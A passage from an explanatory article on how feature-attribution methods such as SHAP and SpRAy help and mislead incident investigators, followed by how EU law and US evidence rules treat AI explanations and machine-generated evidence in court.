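Once the conditions match, the investigator has to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice can decide which cases look related. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, three incidents at the vaccine warehouse could look like this:

| Incident | Input | Thermometer and door scores | Shares | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2,1)$ | 3, 2 | 60%, 40% | Thermometer |
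| 2 | $(4,1)$ | 6, 3 | 67%, 33% | Thermometer |
| 3 | $(1,2)$ | 2, 3 | 40%, 60% | Door |

The straight-line distance between the raw scores of incidents 1 and 2 is 3.16, while the distance between incidents 1 and 3 is only 1.41. By this measure, incident 1 resembles incident 3. To compare the patterns instead of their sizes, the investigator can divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores:

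$$s_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

The distances then become 0.09 and 0.28, so incident 1 resembles incident 2. The rankings agree with this result.

Shares don't show how severe an incident was. A tiny anomaly and a disaster can have the same shares, so the investigator should also keep the total. Rankings leave out even more, because scores of 3 and 2 rank the same as scores of 100 and 2. Leaving out the size of the scores can help when two offices record a feature differently, since Patel's rankings stayed the same after a change that altered the sizes.

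Nguyen and colleagues compared raw and normalised distances when they searched for known attacks. Each case covered the traffic of one internet address over three minutes, described by 53 features such as packet size and the variety of ports. Their attributions were gradients of the detector's training objective.

On the test days, the normalised fingerprints averaged an AUC of 0.962 across five types of attack, compared with 0.947 for the detector's ordinary anomaly score. They were much better at finding spam (0.965 against 0.908) but worse at finding botnet traffic (0.914 against 0.936). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that botnets produce several patterns, which a single average represents poorly.

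A library of normal cases can be useful even if it doesn't identify the cause of an abnormal one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* describes a detector that learned only from the attributions of clean traffic. It missed 0.96% of inputs altered by an attack called DeepFool and wrongly flagged 0.45% of clean inputs.

### Sorting cases into groups

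If no solved case exists, an investigator can let a program group the attributions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) presented an influential method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Its name for a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. The procedure, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) also sets out, is:

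1. Compute an attribution map for each case.
2. Normalise the maps.
3. Measure the similarity between maps and group those that are alike.
4. Examine examples from each group to find out what the model was relying on.

One way to measure the similarity of two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 when the maps are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The setting $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. At a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.14 if $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.61 if $\sigma$ is 2, so a similarity score means little unless the report gives $\sigma$.

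Grouping attributions can reveal patterns that are hard to see in the inputs. In a simulated example from *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), a map of the raw data showed no meaningful groups, but the SHAP values formed four, which reflected the signs of two features that the model used together. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) used Shapley values to group predicted equipment failures after a map of the raw readings had not separated healthy from unhealthy equipment.

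The benefit may be small on other data. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) compared groups of aircraft sensor data with known maintenance categories. Using SHAP values instead of raw readings improved agreement by at most 0.03 with 18 sensors and 0.01 with five, on measures with a maximum of 1.

### How well the groups matched known causes

Nguyen and colleagues divided their training data into 100 groups and checked which ones contained the known attacks. Two groups contained 92.4% of the denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a service with traffic. The other 7.6% were spread over four groups. This would save an analyst a lot of work, but they don't report how much harmless traffic was in the same groups. Without that figure, an analyst can't tell how likely a new member of one of these groups is to be an attack.

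A stricter test comes from Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained image classifiers on data with a known misleading cue, then used SpRAy to sort the images by that cue. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images. In one version of each of these, the cue pointed to the right class in 980 images and the wrong class in 20, which formed two rare groups of ten. The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to each rare group belonged there:

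| Images | Misleading cue | Correct in the two rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Background brightness | 100% and 82% |
| Tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | No usable result and 73% |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable result |

The 20% figure means that SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Some groupings reflected features the researchers hadn't planted. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and in the blond-hair data it often grouped them by background colour.

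Those groupings may accurately reflect what influenced the model, since the bar and the background happened to be associated with particular classes. But an investigator could mistake them for evidence of a shared cause. For instance, ten incident photographs from one camera with a damaged lens might form a group because of the damage, even if the model had failed on them for different reasons.

Delzer and Bender also found that automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels. After trying many settings, they had to draw the group boundaries by hand on maps of the attributions, and they already knew which cue they were looking for. An investigator with a few unexplained incidents would have less data and wouldn't know which cue to look for. Such groups are therefore useful for deciding which cases to examine together, but they are weak evidence that those cases have the same cause.

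### A false match

Drones that relay each other's messages can be attacked in several ways. In a blackhole attack, a compromised drone attracts traffic and discards it. In a wormhole attack, attackers secretly carry messages between two distant points in the network. In *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) trained an XGBoost model to classify traffic as normal or as one of four attacks, including these two. Its F1 score was 95% on test data, but it sometimes confused blackholes with wormholes.

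Blackhole and wormhole attacks had very similar distributions of SHAP values for delay, variation in delay and the number of relays a message passed through. In one case that Zarkadis and Douligeris examine, the model labelled a wormhole as a blackhole. All three features were high, which is typical of both attacks. The packet drop rate and the number of lost packets favoured a blackhole, and only the destination port clearly suggested a wormhole.

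An investigator who compared this explanation with those of solved cases might also have matched it with a blackhole. The explanation would not have corrected the model's mistake, because it described the reasoning that led to the mistake. The investigator would then have wasted time looking for a drone that discards messages.

In other cases, no attribution method could prevent the false match. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish a measurement anomaly, in which only the recorded value is wrong, from a mechanistic anomaly, in which the process itself has changed. Suppose a pump's speed determines the flow through a pipe, and the flow determines the pressure further along. On a common scale, the readings might be:

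| Situation | Pump speed | Flow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty flow meter | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Blocked pipe | 5 | 2 | 2 |

An investigator who has all three readings can tell the fault from the blockage. If the plant has no pressure gauge, the fault and the blockage both produce readings of 5 and 2, so they get the same attributions. Suhr and colleagues show that false readings and real changes are indistinguishable in this way for any variable with nothing downstream of it, provided that both follow the same distribution.

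Their method ranks the explanation with the fewest separate failures first. When the flow reads 2 and the pressure reads 5, one faulty meter is more plausible than a blockage combined with something that restores the pressure. This ranking is sensible for accidents, but an attacker who falsified both readings could make them look like the result of a blocked pipe.

Searching a large archive makes false matches more likely. Suppose two incidents with the same cause pass the similarity threshold 80% of the time, and unrelated incidents pass it 5% of the time. If an archive holds 100 old cases and one of them has the same cause as the new incident, a search has an 80% chance of returning that case and will also return about five unrelated ones. Only about 14% of matches would then be correct. An investigator can estimate both rates from solved cases before relying on a match.

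A match between the explanations of two cases is even weaker evidence about a person. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that SHAP values cannot prove malicious intent on their own, and finding similar values in two cases doesn't change that.

### A missed match

An analyst can also make the opposite error and miss the connection between related cases. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, two of the 100 groups contained 74.3% of the spam, and the remaining 25.7% was scattered over 11 others. An analyst who required related cases to be in the same group would have failed to connect many of these messages with the rest, even though they had the same label.

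This can happen because an attribution depends on everything else in the input as well as on the cause. Suppose two vaccine warehouses have thermometers with the same fault, which makes them read 2 too high. At one warehouse the door has been open for 1, and at the other for 3:

| | First warehouse | Second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $(2,1)$ | $(2,3)$ |
| Output | 5 | 11 |
| Thermometer score | 3 | 5 |
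| Door score | 2 | 6 |
| Output with the thermometer corrected | 1 | 3 |

The thermometer ranks first in one case and the door in the other, so comparing the rankings would classify the cases as different. But correcting the thermometer brings both outputs below 4, the threshold for destroying a batch, so the intervention test shows a connection between the cases that isn't visible in the rankings.

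Closing the door would also have saved both batches, since the output would have been 2 in each case. The investigator still has to find out whether the thermometers were wrong or the doors had been left open too long. Testing both thermometers against a reliable one would show whether they have the same fault.

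## What courts ask of an explanation

If the two warehouses' thermometers turn out to have the same fault, the owner of the destroyed vaccines may sue the manufacturer and offer an attribution report as evidence. A judge then has to decide whether a jury should hear it. A credit applicant whom a model has turned down instead needs an explanation to find out whether the refusal was a mistake, and to object if it was. A report that helps her may lack the detail a judge needs, and adding that detail may make it meaningless to her.

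### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The woman, whom the court papers call CK, complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

Dun & Bradstreet replied that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". A Vienna court later noted that the information she received showed very good credit, even though the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

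A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

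In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a person in CK's position a right to an explanation. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and it must be concise and easy to understand. A company can't meet this standard just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Either could be accurate and complete without helping her understand why she was refused a phone. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

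The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the court confirms that the two assessments differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal.

The judges ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. They also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may still receive an explanation that she can't fully check, but the authority or court can compare it with Dun & Bradstreet's underlying calculation. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues' objection to explanations from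 a party with an interest in the outcome.

### Would attribution scores be enough?

The court doesn't mention feature attribution in its ruling. A short list of attribution scores, explained in plain language, could meet part of the standard, because CK has a right to know which of her data the company used. Forty SHAP values on a log-odds scale would help her little more than the formula.

Even a short list could fail on the point the judges singled out. Suppose a lender requires a score of 50, and a typical customer scores 60. Its model takes off the same 14 points whether an applicant has recently moved house, changed jobs, or done both. An applicant who has done both scores 46 and doesn't get the loan. With the typical customer as the baseline, the Shapley values are −7 for the move and −7 for the job change.

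Staying in her old job would have left her score at 46, because the move alone lowers it by 14 points. But she might reasonably conclude that staying would have raised her score to 53, enough for the loan. From the explanation the judges suggested, she would learn that only the two changes together would have helped. The lender can find this out by altering her data and rerunning the model, without calculating any attribution scores.

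The lender would still have some freedom over which alternatives to mention. For instance, it could tell her about the job and leave out her address. A national court that wanted to prevent this could ask how the score changes when the lender varies each kind of data that influenced it, and the combinations that matter.

The right that CK relied on is also limited to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The operator of a water plant that has been tampered with can't use it to find out why an alarm sounded.

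### Logs and incident reports

The EU's AI Act covers some of what an investigator would need to check such an explanation. Its duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of automatic logging throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Court of Justice decided CK's dispute more than five years after the first court ruling in it, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them long before.

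Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 if somebody has died and within 2 for the most disruptive cases. It also requires them to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is meant to prevent changes like the silent update in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial case.

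Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the right in CK's case, it also covers decisions that weren't solely automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including the logging duties, to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Before an investigator draws any conclusion from a missing log, she has to check whether the duty to keep it applied on the day of the incident.

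### Before a jury hears an expert

American courts ask a different question about the same report. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, her testimony meets four requirements. The table applies them to an attribution report:

| Requirement | What the expert should show | An objection that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
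| Her specialised knowledge will help the jury | The scores bear on a fact in dispute | Both sides agree which readings drove the output and dispute only who altered them |
| She has sufficient facts or data | The input, model version and baseline are the right ones for the incident | The supplier updated the model before she ran it |
| Her principles and methods are reliable | The method has found known causes in earlier tests | The tests measured only whether the scores repeat |
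| She applied them reliably to this case | The settings suit this model, and an intervention test agrees | Her baseline came from summer, and the incident happened in winter |

Rulemakers wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the text in 2023. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that they did so because many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury.

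Courts judge a method's reliability by five factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A judge may weigh these factors differently from case to case.

The standards that control SHAP's use are a good target for an opponent, because two competent examiners can choose different baselines and nobody has settled which is right for a given kind of incident. The error rate is an even better target, while arguing that nobody has reviewed SHAP would gain little.

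If an expert claims to have found the tampered sensor, the court needs to know how often her method picks the wrong one. She could truthfully testify that her sampling error was below 1% even if the sensor her method ranked first was wrong more than half the time, as the top-ranked component was in Fung and colleagues' water-plant tests.

She would also need to have measured her error rate under similar conditions. Suppose she stages 50 sudden attacks on a copy of the plant, and her method identifies the wrong sensor in five. Her error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. If the attacker in the actual case raised the reading slowly over several days, the court can learn very little from those figures, since a method that finds sudden changes can fail on slow ones.

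The judge may also accept the scores but exclude the conclusion drawn from them. The Supreme Court has held that a court may reject an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. In the warehouse case, the scores support the opinion that the temperature reading contributed more than the door, but not that the thermometer was faulty.

### The nearest rulings

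The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected recent rulings on AI evidence for its May meeting. None of them concerns SHAP, LIME or a similar method, but three are similar enough to suggest how a court might react to one.

In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, the federal court in Delaware excluded a patent damages expert's testimony in March 2025. He had relied on two commercial scoring tools. He couldn't explain how the first calculated its scores. He understood the second, but had given its input factors equal values without any reason connecting those values to what a patent is worth. An attribution expert who understood the mathematics but kept the software's default baseline because it was the default would be open to the same objection.

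In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert told a New York state court that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages, but he couldn't recall what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time. An opposing expert could show the same kind of variation in a sampled SHAP explanation if the first examiner had not recorded what is needed to reproduce it.

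The third expert, an engineer in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, also from 2025, was not excluded. He had concluded that a splitting maul had a defective design and then asked ChatGPT to confirm it. The court saw "little risk" that this had impaired his method, because his opinion came from his own analysis and decades of experience. By the same reasoning, attribution scores may attract less criticism if the expert uses them to check conclusions already drawn from logs and intervention tests, though the argument would then also depend less on them.

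### An explanation or a track record

A party might also use an attribution report to defend other disputed evidence, for example by showing that a face-recognition program relied on a suspect's eyes and nose when it reported a match.

The committee's papers excerpt two articles that disagree about how much such an explanation matters. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that an explanation has to represent what the system did, make sense to the person receiving it, and be detailed enough to justify the output. They say nobody can trace a neural network's route from input to conclusion closely enough, so courts should exclude its results. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would let a party rely on good independent tests instead. They borrow an example from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an aircraft that has never flown but comes with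 a detailed explanation of its safety, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no explanation.

For the face match, the program's track record is stronger evidence than a heatmap. The program would probably rely on the eyes and nose whether the match was right or wrong, so a heatmap highlighting them doesn't rule out a wrong match. Feigenson and Carney admit, however, that independent tests of AI programs in the justice system are scarce, partly because the code is often proprietary.

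Attribution is more useful to the party opposing the evidence. Jurs and DeVito mention a program that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another that told huskies from wolves by the snow. Both findings came from attribution methods, although this isn't in the excerpt. Researchers found the tag with heatmaps. The snow example is from the original LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained their classifier on wolves in snow (in the excerpt, the huskies are in the snow). A heatmap that highlights a copyright tag is a good reason to distrust the program, but one that highlights the horse is only a weak reason to trust it.

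### When nobody explains the machine

Rule 702 applies to expert testimony. A technician who runs a SHAP program and prints the chart without knowing how the program works is not giving an expert opinion, so the chart may reach the jury under a much easier test. The party offering the chart must authenticate it, which takes only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the process produces an accurate result.

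In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted AirTag tracking evidence from a woman who couldn't explain how the device worked. She had put the AirTag in an envelope and tracked it to the defendant's home. The court found it sufficient that she had tried the device once before, by mailing it to her brother. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a more worrying example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), writing that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

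The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. A court could admit such evidence without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. Simple scientific instruments were exempt, so the rule would have applied to the model that rejected the vaccines but not to the warehouse's thermometer.

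Of the 59 comments on the proposal, three supported it as it stood, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" would cover emails and dashcam videos. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the rule would not apply to them because they don't express opinions of the kind an expert would give. The American Association for Justice (AAJ), a lawyers' group, doubted that courts would read the rule so narrowly. AAJ (2026) complained of the "vast difference" between a Google Maps result and a mercury thermometer, and many devices fall between the two.

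Other critics feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Capra answered that they can already do so, and with less scrutiny. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the present law, but it doesn't address the American Civil Liberties Union's proposal to require an expert every time. The ACLU pointed out that documents about a police tool often come from the company that sells it, and that nobody can cross-examine a document.

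The vote to publish the rule was 8 to 1, with only the US Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover such evidence. But the existing authentication rules require less proof and are not mainly about reliability, as the AirTag case shows.

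It is harder to tell how often the problem arises. In testimony published by the U.S. Courts (2026), one witness said he or she had found no case, as of January 2026, in which a party offered a generative model's conclusions without an expert. That search didn't cover older kinds of AI such as face recognition. According to the ACLU, prosecutors often introduce the results of investigative tools through police officers who know only how to operate the tools.

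### The redraft and the autumn meeting

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred a revised version. Furman reports that this version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

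The draft note that accompanies the rule would matter a good deal to forensic examiners. Under the note, judges should consider whether the developers' tests resemble the case at hand, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The last point repeats the wording of a public comment by Robert Thies, a lawyer.

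The new wording may also exclude attribution software. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A SHAP program makes none of these, at least in the ordinary sense, since it calculates scores for a model that does. A court could treat the scores as part of the model's output, but under the earlier term "machine-generated" it would not have had to decide whether they were.

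The committee decided to have experts in technology and law examine the revised rule before sending it out for any further comment, partly to find out whether courts need a rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee scheduled a symposium on the question for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists the committee's meeting that month as planned for the 15th in Boston. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, which falls short of a decision to abandon it. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027. For now, an attribution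 report from an expert has to satisfy Rule 702, while one without an expert may have to pass only the authentication test.

### Admitted, believed, liable

A judge who admits an attribution report decides only that the jury may hear it, and the jurors can still give it no weight. The warehouse's supplier might accept that the Shapley values are correct for the logged readings and then show that somebody could have edited the log. The report would stay in evidence, but the jurors would have little reason to rely on it. In a criminal trial, they would also need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, a much higher standard than the judge applied when admitting the report.

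The committee worried that jurors might trust a machine too readily because they can't watch it being cross-examined. Its draft note suggests instructing jurors that machine evidence can be wrong. An earlier version would have warned them against assuming that evidence was either reliable or unreliable just because a machine had produced it. The May version mentions only the assumption that it is reliable.

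Even if the jurors believe the report, the vaccines' owner must also show that the defendant owed it a duty and breached it. If the thermometer's maker had warned customers to recalibrate every year and the warehouse never did, an accurate account of how the reading led to the batch being rejected might help the maker more than the owner. In the Uber crash, too, the evidence about who should have acted came from video, company policies and interviews.

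The legal question in a case about an AI failure can have little to do with how the model works. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a 2025 Missouri case, a man sued after police arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match from face-recognition software. The court allowed him to pursue a claim that the St. Louis police department had failed to train its officers to use the software. An attribution map might show which parts of the picture produced the match, but the department's training records will be more useful for that claim.
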